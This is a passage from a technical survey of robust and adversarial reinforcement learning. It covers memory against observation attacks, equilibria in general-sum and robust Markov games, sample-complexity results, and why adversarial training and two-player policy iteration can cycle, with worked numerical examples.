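Memory can help an agent when an adversary chooses its observations, although it gave no advantage in Shapley's setting. Against a fixed adversary, a single protagonist faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which it receives signals that depend on the state instead of seeing the state. The best policy generally uses past signals and actions.

How much memory helps in the two-state game depends on what else the agents know:

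- If they know that play starts in $s_1$, they can pick the same action once and different actions from then on. This earns 100 without any use of the observations.
- If they know neither the start nor their rewards, memory can't raise the total above 100, because the argument with two copies also covers policies with memory.
- If they can see their rewards, they can pick different actions first. A reward of 1 tells them that they are in $s_2$, where they should continue. A reward of 0 tells them that they are in $s_1$, where they should pick the same action once and then different actions. This guarantees 99 from $s_1$ and 100 from $s_2$, which is almost the fixed point.

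He et al. report that in their experiments, policies using several recent observations outperformed policies using only the latest one. They also extend their existence theorem to such policies, but the extension relies on the same construction, which handles one true state at a time.

A more systematic approach is to track which states are possible. After each step, the protagonist keeps the states that it could have reached from the previous set and that could have produced the new observation. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) introduced a learning method based on these sets, and *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) modifies it. Both methods choose the action whose lowest estimated value across the possible states is highest. When estimating future value, the 2024 method again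 assumes the worst possible state at the next step, while the 2026 method uses the best action for the true next state, which a simulator can supply during training.

The two-state game shows how far apart these estimates can be. Suppose both states are possible and the agents never learn more. Each action then earns nothing in one of the two states. The pessimistic estimate assumes that state at every step and gives a value of 0. The greedy estimate assumes that the agents will see the true state from the next step on and gives a value of 99. Choosing actions by coin toss guarantees 50. The pessimistic estimate is too low because no true sequence of states makes every policy earn nothing at every step, and the greedy estimate is too high because the agents never get the information it assumes. An estimate can still rank actions usefully when its values are wrong, so this example does not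 show which method learns better policies.

Once the protagonist has memory, it also matters whether the adversary has it too. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) analyzes how far observation probabilities can shift before a given policy loses more than a chosen amount of value. In one version of the problem, the shift depends only on the action and the resulting state, while in the other it may also depend on the history of play. The adversary in the second version can do everything the first can, so a policy can never tolerate a larger shift in the second version than in the first.

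### When the ordinary policy is already robust

The fixed point is the value the protagonist would get if it saw the true state. In some problems, a stationary policy can still reach that value. It can do so if and only if, for every observation, one action is optimal in all the true states that could have produced it. The two-state game does not meet this condition because either state can produce either observation, and the two states require different actions.

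In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study an adversary that can show the agent only states with the same optimal actions as the true state. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy, which is deterministic and stationary, is then best from every state under attack, because whatever it sees, it takes an action that is optimal in the true state. An earlier version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), reached the same conclusion by assuming that disturbances never change the optimal action in any state.

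Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the condition loses little generality, because the exceptions make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks. But these exceptions lie near boundaries where the best action changes, for example from accelerating to braking. A car may cross such a boundary on every trip, and an adversary can wait until it does. The paper's theory also assumes finitely many actions. If the best steering angle varies smoothly with position, two nearby positions will rarely have exactly the same optimal action.

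If the ordinary optimal policy is robust, why do attacks on trained networks succeed? The paper explains that standard training keeps the average error of the network's value estimates small, but a few observations can still have large errors, and an adversary can search for them. The paper therefore trains the network to reduce its largest error.

Zhang and colleagues take a different approach that allows the best action to vary a little between neighboring states. They prove that the adversary can lower a policy's value by at most

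$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D$ is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted observation can cause. They measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of actions. This result led them to add a penalty for such changes during training, which made policies considerably more robust to the attacks they tried.

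The bound is a weak guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is 19,802. The largest possible loss is 100, so the bound is uninformative unless $D$ is below about 0.005. It also compares a policy only with its own performance without an attack. In the two-state game, the policy of always picking different actions has $D = 0$ and loses nothing to the adversaries, but it earns 0 from $s_1$ even without them.

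### When a teammate may be the adversary

Agents can also be uncertain about one another. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) considers an adversary that may take control of one team member for a whole episode, rather than altering observations. The other members don't know which one it controls, if any. The paper models this as a Bayesian game, in which chance gives each agent a type at the start and the other agents form beliefs about it. Here the types are cooperative and adversarial.

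The paper distinguishes two equilibrium concepts. In an ex ante equilibrium, agents weigh the possible types by their initial probabilities. In an ex interim equilibrium, they update these probabilities from what they have seen. Suppose lifting a load together earns 2 with a cooperative teammate and 0 with an adversarial one, while working alone earns 1. If the teammate is adversarial with probability 0.4, lifting earns 1.2 on average, so an agent that relies on the initial probability keeps trying to lift. An agent that updates its belief starts working alone once the probability of an adversarial teammate exceeds 1/2.

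The paper states that both kinds of equilibrium exist in finite games when agents use stationary policies, and that the ex interim policy does at least as well as the other in the long run. The second result relies on the agents' beliefs converging to the true types. If an attacker behaves like a cooperative teammate until a critical moment, the other agents can't learn its type before then, so the long-run advantage may arrive too late. In experiments that included the video game StarCraft II, the method did better than earlier ones against several kinds of attack, including attacks on observations.

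These beliefs are about the teammates' types and do not by themselves solve the problem of an unknown state. The paper's definition requires a policy that is best at every true state after every history. If the history does not reveal the state, two states can again require different actions from the same policy, even when every teammate is cooperative.

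## What does the equilibrium mean when several agents have different goals?

In the games so far, one side's gain was the other's loss. Cars in traffic, firms in a market and robots in a warehouse have goals that partly conflict and partly agree. Games between such agents are called general-sum games. They still have Markov perfect equilibria, but different equilibria can have different values, and an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees its value against every opponent.

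### Existence without a method

In 1964, Fink and Takahashi each proved that every finite discounted Markov game has a Markov perfect equilibrium in stationary policies, whatever the players' rewards. The proof maps each profile of stationary policies to the set of profiles in which every player best-responds to it. This set is convex because a best response can mix the optimal actions at a state in any proportions, and a limit of best responses is also a best response. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some profile therefore belongs to its own set, so each player in it is best-responding to the others. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding that profile.

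An obvious way to compute an equilibrium is to adapt Shapley's method by guessing the value of each state to each player, finding a Nash equilibrium of every stage game, and using its payoffs as the next guess. Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q algorithm (2003) does this from samples. Garrido-Merchán explains why the method fails in general and concludes that "existence is all that transfers" from the zero-sum theory.

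One problem is that a stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. In this example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents even have the same goal, and each cell shows the payoff that both receive:

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| First agent: B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| First agent: C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both agents playing A, both playing B and both playing C are equilibria. If the agents play this game at every step with $\gamma = 0.9$, the state is worth 100, 60 or 40 respectively, and each value satisfies the Bellman equation for its own equilibrium. Unlike in a zero-sum game, the agents can't safely combine policies from different equilibria. If one always plays A and the other always plays B, the state is worth −200. An agent that expects its partner to choose at random does best with C, which averages 1.33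 per step against −3.33 for A and −4.67 for B, so cautious learners may end up in the worst of these three equilibria.

Even when each stage game has a single equilibrium, a small change in the game's payoffs can cause a large change in a player's equilibrium payoff. Suppose a driver waiting at a junction gets 10 if another driver lets it in and 0 otherwise. The other driver gets 1 for yielding and 0.99 for driving on. If the 0.99 rises by 0.02 to 1.01, the other driver stops yielding, and the waiting driver's equilibrium payoff falls from 10 to 0. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because when one player is nearly indifferent between two outcomes, so is the opponent. Shapley's contraction argument relies on small payoff changes having small effects, so it doesn't extend to Nash values. The convergence theorem for Nash-Q assumes that the stage games encountered during learning either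 all have an outcome that is best for everyone or all have a saddle point. Garrido-Merchán says this effectively limits the theorem to cooperative and zero-sum games.

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a jump over a whole game. A fisherman chooses between legal and illegal fishing while the police decide whether to patrol, and the fisherman loses the licence after 100 punishments. The computed equilibrium leads to a revoked licence when one environment parameter is 0.049 and to no punishment when it is 0.051.

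One response is to change the equilibrium concept. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses risk-averse players who choose better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one. Their equilibrium is unique and varies smoothly with the estimated payoffs. At the junction, suppose the other driver picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{10u}$, where $u$ is its payoff. The probability of yielding then falls from 0.525 to 0.475, and the waiting driver's payoff falls from 5.25 to 4.75. However, players no longer best-respond exactly, so the result is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

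### Q-values that do not determine the policy

In a zero-sum game, a correct table of $Q$-values is enough to compute an equilibrium policy at every state. Garrido-Merchán reports that Zinkevich and colleagues disproved the same claim for general-sum games in 2005 by presenting pairs of games that have identical $Q$-values but different unique equilibria.

The following pair shows how this can happen. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns holding a token. Whoever has it can keep it or send it to the other, and $\gamma = 0.75$. The two games differ only in their rewards:

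| Move | Rewards in game 1 (Ann, Bob) | Rewards in game 2 (Ann, Bob) | Equilibrium $Q$-values in both games (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| Ann sends | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Bob keeps | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| Bob sends | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

Neither game has an equilibrium in deterministic stationary policies. If Ann always keeps the token, Bob's best response is to keep it when he has it. But if Bob keeps it, Ann does better by sending it. If Ann sends it, Bob does better by sending it back, and Ann then does better by keeping it again. In the only stationary equilibrium of game 1, Ann sends with probability 2/3 and Bob with probability 5/12. In game 2, both send with probability 1/2.

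At equilibrium, Ann's $Q$-values for keeping and sending are equal, so she can't use them to determine how often to do each. Her probability has to make Bob indifferent, and that depends on how his rewards are split between now and later. The $Q$-values combine present and future rewards into one number, so no rule that computes a policy from them alone can give the equilibrium in both games.

Players never need to randomize in zero-sum games where they take turns, so this difficulty comes entirely from the players' differing goals. It also affects computation. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) shows that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard when two players take turns, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class PPAD.

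### When each player has its own worst case

A robust Markov game adds uncertainty about the rules to a game with several players. Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall introduced the model in 2011, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, brought it into reinforcement learning. The players see the true state, but each knows only that the rewards and transition probabilities at state $s$ lie in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_i(s)$. A profile of stationary policies $\pi$ is a Markov perfect robust Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every state $s$, $\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)$ is a mix $x$ that attains the maximum in

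$$V_i(s) = \max_{x} \min_{(r,P)\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_i(s)} \sum_{a} x(a_i)\,\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\Bigl[r_i(a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid a)\,V_i(s')\Bigr].$$

Here $a$ lists every player's action, and $a_{-i}$ lists every action except player $i$'s. With the other players' policies fixed, player $i$ faces the robust planning problem from earlier sections. Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the states and actions are finite and the uncertainty sets are compact.

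The minimum is taken separately for each player $i$. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe it as the move of an imaginary player, nature, which may act differently against each agent. Two players with exactly opposite rewards can therefore have different worst cases. Roch and Wang (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* that the saddle-point argument then fails, even with discounting.

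In the matrix from state 1 of the two-state game, the protagonist receives 0 or 3 for its first option and 2 or −1 for its second, and the adversary receives the negative. Suppose the 3 could be anything from 2 to 4. The protagonist plans for its worst case, 2, while the adversary plans for its own worst case, in which the protagonist receives 4.

In the robust equilibrium, the protagonist picks its first option with probability 3/7, which makes the adversary indifferent when the entry is 4. The adversary picks its first option with probability 3/5, which makes the protagonist indifferent when the entry is 2. The protagonist's worst-case value is 0.8 and the adversary's is −1.14. These add up to −0.34, although the players' payoffs sum to zero for any single true value of the entry.

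This equilibrium doesn't protect either player against the other. The next table compares three pairs of policies by what they guarantee when both the opponent and the uncertain entry are as unfavorable as possible:

| Pair of policies | Protagonist's first option | Protagonist gets at least | Adversary's first option | Adversary loses at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium if the entry is known to be 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
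| Robust Nash equilibrium | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Best guarantee for each player | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.14 |

The robust equilibrium policies have the weakest guarantees in the table, weaker even than the policies that ignore the uncertainty. The protagonist's 0.8 depends on the adversary playing its part of the equilibrium. If the entry is really 2 and the adversary finds out, it can pick its second option every time and hold the protagonist to 0.29.

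The word "robust" therefore means different things in the two theories. In a robust Markov game, a player guards against uncertainty in the rules but assumes that the other players keep to their equilibrium policies. In the adversarial training of Pinto and colleagues, a single adversary represents everything that might go wrong. If that adversary controlled both the opponent's option and the uncertain entry, the game would again be zero-sum, and its solution would be the protagonist's policy in the last row.

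With average reward instead of discounting, a stationary robust equilibrium may not even exist. Roch and Wang give an example of a zero-sum robust game without one, with three states and two actions. They prove that one exists if all the states are connected under every stationary joint policy and admissible transition rule, or under a weaker connectivity condition of the kind described earlier for single agents.

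### Two firms that distrust their model

Economists have their own version, based on Hansen and Sargent's work on decision makers who doubt their models. It returns to the duopoly, the setting for which Maskin and Tirole developed Markov perfect equilibrium. Two firms produce $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the same good, and the price is $a_0 - a_1(q_1+q_2)$. Each period, firm $i$ chooses a change $u$ in its output, which costs $\kappa u^2$, so its profit is

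$$\Pi_i(q_1,q_2,u) = q_i\,\bigl[a_0 - a_1(q_1+q_2)\bigr] - \kappa u^2.$$

Each firm worries that outputs will not evolve as its model predicts. It imagines a malevolent second self that shifts both firms' next outputs by $cv$, where $c$ is a fixed number and $v$ is the second self's choice. The second self wants to lower the firm's value but pays a penalty $\theta_i v^2$ for the shift. If firm $i$ follows the rule $u = f_i(q_1,q_2)$, the paired Bellman equations are

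$$V_1(q_1,q_2) = \max_u \Bigl\{\Pi_1(q_1,q_2,u) + \gamma \min_v \bigl[\theta_1 v^2 + V_1(q_1 + u + cv,\; q_2 + f_2(q_1,q_2) + cv)\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

$$V_2(q_1,q_2) = \max_u \Bigl\{\Pi_2(q_1,q_2,u) + \gamma \min_v \bigl[\theta_2 v^2 + V_2(q_1 + f_1(q_1,q_2) + cv,\; q_2 + u + cv)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

Each firm's equation contains the other firm's rule, so the equations have to be solved together. In equilibrium, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the choices of $u$ that attain the two maxima.

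A very large $\theta_i$ penalizes any shift so heavily that the second self makes none, which gives the ordinary Markov perfect equilibrium. A smaller $\theta_i$ means that agent $i$ distrusts its model more. If $\theta_i$ is too small, the second self can gain without limit from ever larger shifts, and the equations have no solution.

Outputs vary continuously, so Fink's theorem for finite games doesn't apply. Economists instead look for linear rules $f_i$, which give quadratic values, and iterate backward from a final date until the rules stop changing.

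In one computed example, the price is $10 - 2(q_1+q_2)$, $\gamma = 0.96$ and $\kappa = 12$. Firm 1 distrusts the model more, with $\theta_1 = 0.02$ against $\theta_2 = 0.04$. If the model is correct, firm 1 produces substantially less than in the ordinary equilibrium and firm 2 about the same, so the price is higher. Each firm knows the other's rule, but they forecast different prices under their worst-case models. As in the matrix example, no single worst-case model describes both players' plans.

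### Robustness as a penalty

McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, show that a robust game can be rewritten as an ordinary game in which players pay a penalty that depends on their policies. Suppose a player uses the mix $x$ against the mix $y$ in a game with estimated payoffs $M$, and the true payoffs are $M + E$ for some error $E$ in a set $\mathcal{E}$. The player's worst case is

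$$\min_{E \in \mathcal{E}} x^\top (M+E)\,y = x^\top M y - \Omega(x,y), \qquad \Omega(x,y) = \max_{E \in \mathcal{E}} \bigl(-x^\top E\,y\bigr).$$

The two games have the same payoffs and therefore the same equilibria. McMahan and colleagues apply this equivalence state by state to Markov games with uncertain rewards and prove a similar result for uncertain transitions. Practitioners often add this kind of penalty, called a regulariser, to stabilise training.

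The shape of the uncertainty set determines the penalty. In the matrix example, the penalty is the probability of landing in the uncertain cell. If the squared errors in all cells can add up to at most $\alpha^2$, the penalty is $\alpha\,\|x\|\,\|y\|$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two players' action probabilities and $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities in $x$. This norm is 1 for a player that always picks the same action and about 0.71 for one that tosses a fair coin between two. Spreading probability over more actions is safer because errors of a limited total size do the most harm when they can be concentrated on one cell.

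McMahan and colleagues also cover the entropy bonus, a common reward for randomizing, but the robust interpretation is less convincing here. The set of admissible rewards depends on the player's own policy, so it is hard to interpret as uncertainty about the world. The set printed in their example also has a sign error, which makes its worst case subtract the bonus instead of adding it. With the sign corrected, every admissible reward is at least as high as the estimated one, so guarding against this set doesn't protect the player from worse conditions.

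### A zero-sum game that is hard to solve

Robust games are still hard to solve after the rewriting. McMahan and colleagues prove that computing a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for a single matrix game between two players with opposite estimated payoffs. An ordinary zero-sum game can be solved with a linear program, but the robust version is harder because uncertainty can turn a zero-sum game into any other two-player game.

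To illustrate the construction, we can change the coordination game from the start of this section so that the first agent receives the amounts in the table and the second loses the same amounts. The estimated game is then zero-sum. The first agent trusts these payoffs, but the second thinks its payoff in each cell could be as low as the table's entry minus 20. When both play A, this worst case equals the second agent's estimated payoff of −10. When one plays A and the other B, the worst case is −40, while the estimate is +20.

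In its worst case, the second agent therefore gets 20 less than the first agent. This difference is constant, so it doesn't affect the second agent's choices, and the two agents behave as if they shared a goal. The game has the same equilibria as before, worth 10, 6 and 4 to the first agent, even though every gain for the first agent is estimated to be a loss for the second.

The same construction works for any pair of payoff matrices once a large enough constant is subtracted from one of them, so an efficient method for solving robust zero-sum games would also solve all two-player matrix games. McMahan and colleagues show that uncertain transitions cause the same difficulty in games with only two states and two steps.

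They also identify a class of games with uncertain rewards that can be solved efficiently. In these games, each player's penalty is a sum of one term that depends only on its own mix and another that depends only on its opponent's. For example, if the error in a player's payoff depends only on its own action, the penalty depends only on its own mix. A player cannot change a term that depends only on the opponent's mix, so that term can be dropped. If $\Omega_1(x)$ and $\Omega_2(y)$ are the terms that remain, both players' choices are the same as in the zero-sum game with payoff

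$$x^\top M y - \Omega_1(x) + \Omega_2(y),$$

which has a saddle point because the penalties are convex. The penalty in the matrix example is a product of the two players' probabilities and doesn't split in this way. Even when it does split, the protagonist's equilibrium policy still takes account of the opponent's penalty $\Omega_2$, so it need not be the policy with the best guarantee.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

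Nash equilibria are hard to compute, so learning theorists often use weaker concepts. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and tells each player which action to take. No player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator while the others follow it. A correlated equilibrium is stricter because no player can gain by deviating even after hearing its own instruction. Both concepts have robust versions, in which each player evaluates its payoff in its own worst case.

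Suppose two approaching drivers can each keep left, keep right or stop. A driver that stops gets 0. A driver that keeps moving gets −1 if the other moves on the conflicting side and 1 otherwise. A mediator tells both to keep left with probability 0.45, to keep right with probability 0.45, and to stop with probability 0.1. Following the mediator earns 0.9 on average. Deciding in advance to keep to one side earns $0.45 - 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.1$ and deciding to stop earns 0, so following the mediator is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver told to stop knows that the other was also told to stop and would get 1 by driving on.

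Both kinds of equilibrium satisfy linear inequalities, so a linear program can find one for any stage game. In a game with a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can solve the last step first and work backward. Shi and colleagues use this approach for robust games, computing each player's payoffs under that player's own worst case.

The resulting policy depends on the current state and the number of steps left. Requiring a stationary policy makes the problem hard again. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that in discounted games it is PPAD-hard to find a stationary policy that is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium from every state. The result holds for two players with two actions each, even when only one player influences the next state. An algorithm can't work backward in these games because they have no last step, and the values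 in each stage game depend on the policy it is trying to find.

A coarse correlated equilibrium also gives less information about each agent alone, because the drivers need the mediator's signal when they meet, not just during training. In a two-player zero-sum matrix game, the players can ignore the signal. If each one chooses actions at the overall frequencies in its own instructions, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Robust games generally lack this property, because the players' worst-case payoffs no longer sum to zero.

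### How much data is needed?

Recent theory asks how many samples a learner needs to find an approximate robust equilibrium. Shi and colleagues assume a generative model, meaning a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and any joint action. The transition probabilities may differ from the simulator's by up to $\sigma_i$ in total variation distance. For $S$ states, $H$ steps and $A_i$ actions for agent $i$, their method finds a robust equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$ with a number of samples of order

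$$\frac{S H^3 \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\Bigl\{H, \frac{1}{\min_i \sigma_i}\Bigr\},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. This counts samples only and assumes that some solver can find the equilibrium of each stage game. They also prove that no method can succeed with fewer samples than the same expression with the largest $A_i$ in place of the product. For ten agents with five actions each, the product is 9,765,625 and the largest $A_i$ is 5, so the two bounds are far apart.

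*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have no such simulator and learn only by playing. If the uncertainty set includes transitions to states that the training environment never reaches, the agents get no data about the conditions they are supposed to guard against. Farhat and colleagues construct a game where this happens and every learning method keeps making errors, so that its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Under an extra assumption that rules this out, their algorithm needs about as many samples as Shi and colleagues' does. For uncertainty sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, the bound contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which is more than $10^{86}$ for ten steps. They note that a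 factor based on the smallest transition probability can replace it.

Farhat and colleagues argued that dependence on the number of joint actions might be unavoidable, because an agent has to know the whole transition rule to find its worst case. Two papers from 2026 avoid this dependence by aiming for coarse correlated equilibria. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, do so for very large state spaces whose transitions and rewards are linear in $d$ known features, but they change the uncertainty set. Each agent averages the transition probabilities over the other agents' actions and then allows for errors in that average, instead of a separate error after every joint action.

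*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) keeps the standard uncertainty set, which allows a separate error for every joint action. Its method uses one batch of simulator samples per round as feedback for all the agents, and only the size of the largest agent's action set affects how many samples it needs.

| Result | Source of data | Equilibrium | Growth with the number of actions | Growth with accuracy |
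|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Simulator | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated | Product over agents | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Farhat and colleagues | Play | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated | Product over agents | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Gai and Shi | Simulator | Coarse correlated | Through $d$ only | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Wang | Simulator | Coarse correlated | Largest single agent | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |

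Wang's result is consistent with the lower bounds of Farhat and colleagues, which concern Nash equilibria learned through play. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of samples Wang's method needs by 16, compared with 4 for the older method, so the older method may need less data when there are two or three agents and the accuracy target is strict. With ten agents, Wang's method will usually need less data because its sample count depends less on the number of joint actions.

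## Does adversarial training reach the fixed point?

Adversarial training is not guaranteed to reach the fixed point. Value iteration reaches it by solving a stage game at every state in every round, a step that adversarial training skips. Adversarial training instead alternates between the two players, training each against a frozen opponent. Each turn is an ordinary learning problem, but the alternation can cycle even when every turn finds an exact solution. Researchers have proved convergence for modified versions of the training loop, nearly always in games with finitely many states or in linear systems.

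### The training loop

Pinto and colleagues train their two networks like this:

```
start with random networks for the protagonist and the adversary
repeat N_iter times:
    repeat N_protagonist times:        (adversary frozen)
        play several episodes
        update the protagonist to raise its return
    repeat N_adversary times:          (protagonist frozen)
        play several episodes
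        update the adversary to lower the protagonist's return
return both networks
```

Each update uses a policy gradient method, which adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that improves its average return. The outer loop has no test for convergence and stops after a preset number of rounds, which was 100 for the pendulum and 500 for the other robots.

Most methods for Markov games solve a minimax problem at each iteration. Pinto and colleagues avoid this because they consider it typically intractable. Their updates need only an estimate of how much better or worse than average each action does against the current opponent.

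To see what this gives up, write $\mu$ for the protagonist's policy, $\nu$ for the adversary's, and $G_s[V]$ for the stage game at state $s$ as before. If each phase ran to completion, the two phases would find the fixed points of two different operators:

$$(T^{\nu}V)(s) = \max_a \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\,G_s[V](a,b), \qquad (T_{\mu}V)(s) = \min_b \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,G_s[V](a,b).$$

Both operators are contractions. The fixed point of the first is the best return available against the frozen adversary, which is at least $V^*$, and that of the second is the worst-case value of the frozen protagonist, which is at most $V^*$. Shapley's operator instead takes the value of the stage game, with both sides optimizing together, and stays the same from round to round, whereas the operator in the training loop changes whenever the opponent does. The contraction argument therefore proves convergence within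 a phase, but not that the two fixed points get closer from one round to the next. As Garrido-Merchán notes, an opponent that is still learning can't be treated as part of the environment.

### Perfect best responses can cycle

The robot on its spot shows that the two fixed points may never get closer. The robot moves off the spot if it and the adversary push in the same direction, and the equilibrium is for both to choose a direction by coin toss, which is worth 2.37. Suppose the adversary starts by always pushing left, and each phase finds an exact deterministic best response:

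| Phase | Robot pushes | Adversary pushes | Return after the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot trains | Left | Left | 4.74 |
| Adversary trains | Left | Right | 0 |
| Robot trains | Right | Right | 4.74 |
| Adversary trains | Right | Left | 0 |

The cycle repeats after these four phases. Every protagonist in it has a worst-case value of 0, however long training lasts. The returns in the last column average 2.37, so a training curve smoothed over whole rounds would be flat at the value of the game.

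This cycle occurs because the equilibrium requires randomizing and these best responses are deterministic. But cycles can also occur in games where nobody needs to randomize. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) describes a result Condon proved in 1990 for games in which only one player acts in each state. If both players compute a best response in every episode, they can cycle without approaching an equilibrium, even with exact values. The same can happen if both use policy iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly evaluates a policy and then improves it. If one player uses policy iteration while the other computes a full best response each time, the process converges.

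### Policy iteration for two players

A planner who knows the rules of a finite game can update both policies together. In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method with two steps:

1. Solve the stage game at every state for the current guess $V$, and take a saddle point of each as the new pair of policies.
2. Compute the return from each state if both players keep to these policies forever, and use it as the next guess.

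The first step keeps the part of Shapley's method that adversarial training drops. The second replaces one round of value iteration with a system of linear equations that accounts for the whole future, which usually saves many rounds. According to Badger and colleagues, the method converges under certain restrictive conditions, but Van der Wal showed in 1978 that it can loop forever.

A game with one state shows how this happens. A robot can work or wait. If it waits, it loses 1 and play continues. If it works, the adversary chooses between letting play continue, which earns the robot 1, and ending the game, which earns it 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the value is 0: the robot works and the adversary ends the game at once. Starting from a guess of 10, the method does this:

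| Guess | Robot | Adversary | Return if both keep to this forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Waits | Makes no difference | −10 |
| −10 | Works | Lets play continue | 10 |

If the future is worth 10, the robot should wait, giving up 1 to prevent the adversary from ending the game. But a robot that waits forever gets −10. If the future is worth −10, the adversary should give up 1 to keep the game going, but a robot that works forever against such an adversary gets 10. Each policy makes sense under the guess that produced it, but following it forever makes that guess wrong. Value iteration avoids this problem. Starting from 10, its estimate falls to 8, then 6.2, and reaches 0 in the seventh round.

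An older remedy, the Hoffman–Karp method, evaluates the protagonist's new policy against a best-responding adversary. In this game it goes from 10 to −10 and then to 0, where it stops. The method always converges, but each evaluation involves solving a whole Markov decision process.

Filar and Tolwinski proposed a repair in 1991 that takes less computation. Their method computes the same step as Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's, then shortens it until the sum of the squared Bellman residuals over all states falls enough. A state's Bellman residual is the amount by which a guess fails to satisfy the minimax Bellman equation there. In the game above, half a step from 10 leads to 0. The sum falls with every step, so the method can't return to an earlier guess, and Filar and Tolwinski claimed to prove that it converges.

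Badger and colleagues found a gap in the proof and a three-state game that exploits it. The protagonist has no decisions to make, and $\gamma$ is 0.6. In the first state it loses 0.71, and the adversary sends it either to a good state that pays 0.5 forever or to a bad state that costs 0.5 forever. From a guess of zero everywhere, the two destinations look equally good. If the adversary's tie-break picks the good state, the method works out a step toward the resulting values. For a fraction $t$ of that step, the sum of squared residuals is

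$$1 + 0.12\,t + 1.13\,t^2,$$

which is larger than its starting value of 1 for every positive $t$. As soon as the two destinations have different values, the adversary wants the bad one, and the error at the first state grows. No step is short enough to help, so the search for a step length never ends. The other tie-break would have led to the right answer in a single step. Starting from a different constant doesn't help, because the tie remains.

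Their own method, residual conditioned policy iteration (RCPI), computes the same full step as Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method and accepts it if it shrinks the largest residual by at least the factor $\gamma$. Otherwise, it applies a limited number of rounds of value iteration to correct the result. If that fails, it returns to the old guess and does one round of value iteration from there. The residual therefore shrinks at least as fast as in value iteration. With no corrections allowed, RCPI rejects six proposed steps in the one-state game before it accepts the step to 0.

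The check costs little. These are median runtimes on the larger problems in their tests, with discount factors up to 0.999:

| Problem set | RCPI | Value iteration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov games | 2.3 s | 253 s | 110 |
| Robust inventory management | 84.8 s | 23,630 s | 279 |
| Robust gambler's ruin | 54.3 s | 106.6 s | 2 |
| Robust grid world | 23.7 s | 145.2 s | 6 |

Badger and colleagues describe RCPI as several orders of magnitude faster than other convergent methods. In these medians, it is between 2 and a little over 100 times faster than value iteration. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method had similar median runtimes, but it got stuck in a cycle on some inventory problems. All of these methods need the rules of the game and a list of its states, so they can't replace the training loop for a simulated robot with continuous positions. But they do suggest that it is useful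 to measure progress on the minimax equation itself, instead of assuming that two separate improvements produce overall progress.

### Small steps can also cycle

Training updates neural networks in small gradient steps rather than jumping to a best response, but this doesn't always solve the problem. The standard counterexample has payoff $xy$, where the protagonist picks the number $x$ to raise the payoff and the adversary picks $y$ to lower it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. Matching pennies has this form if $x$ and $y$ measure how biased the two players' coins are.

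If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

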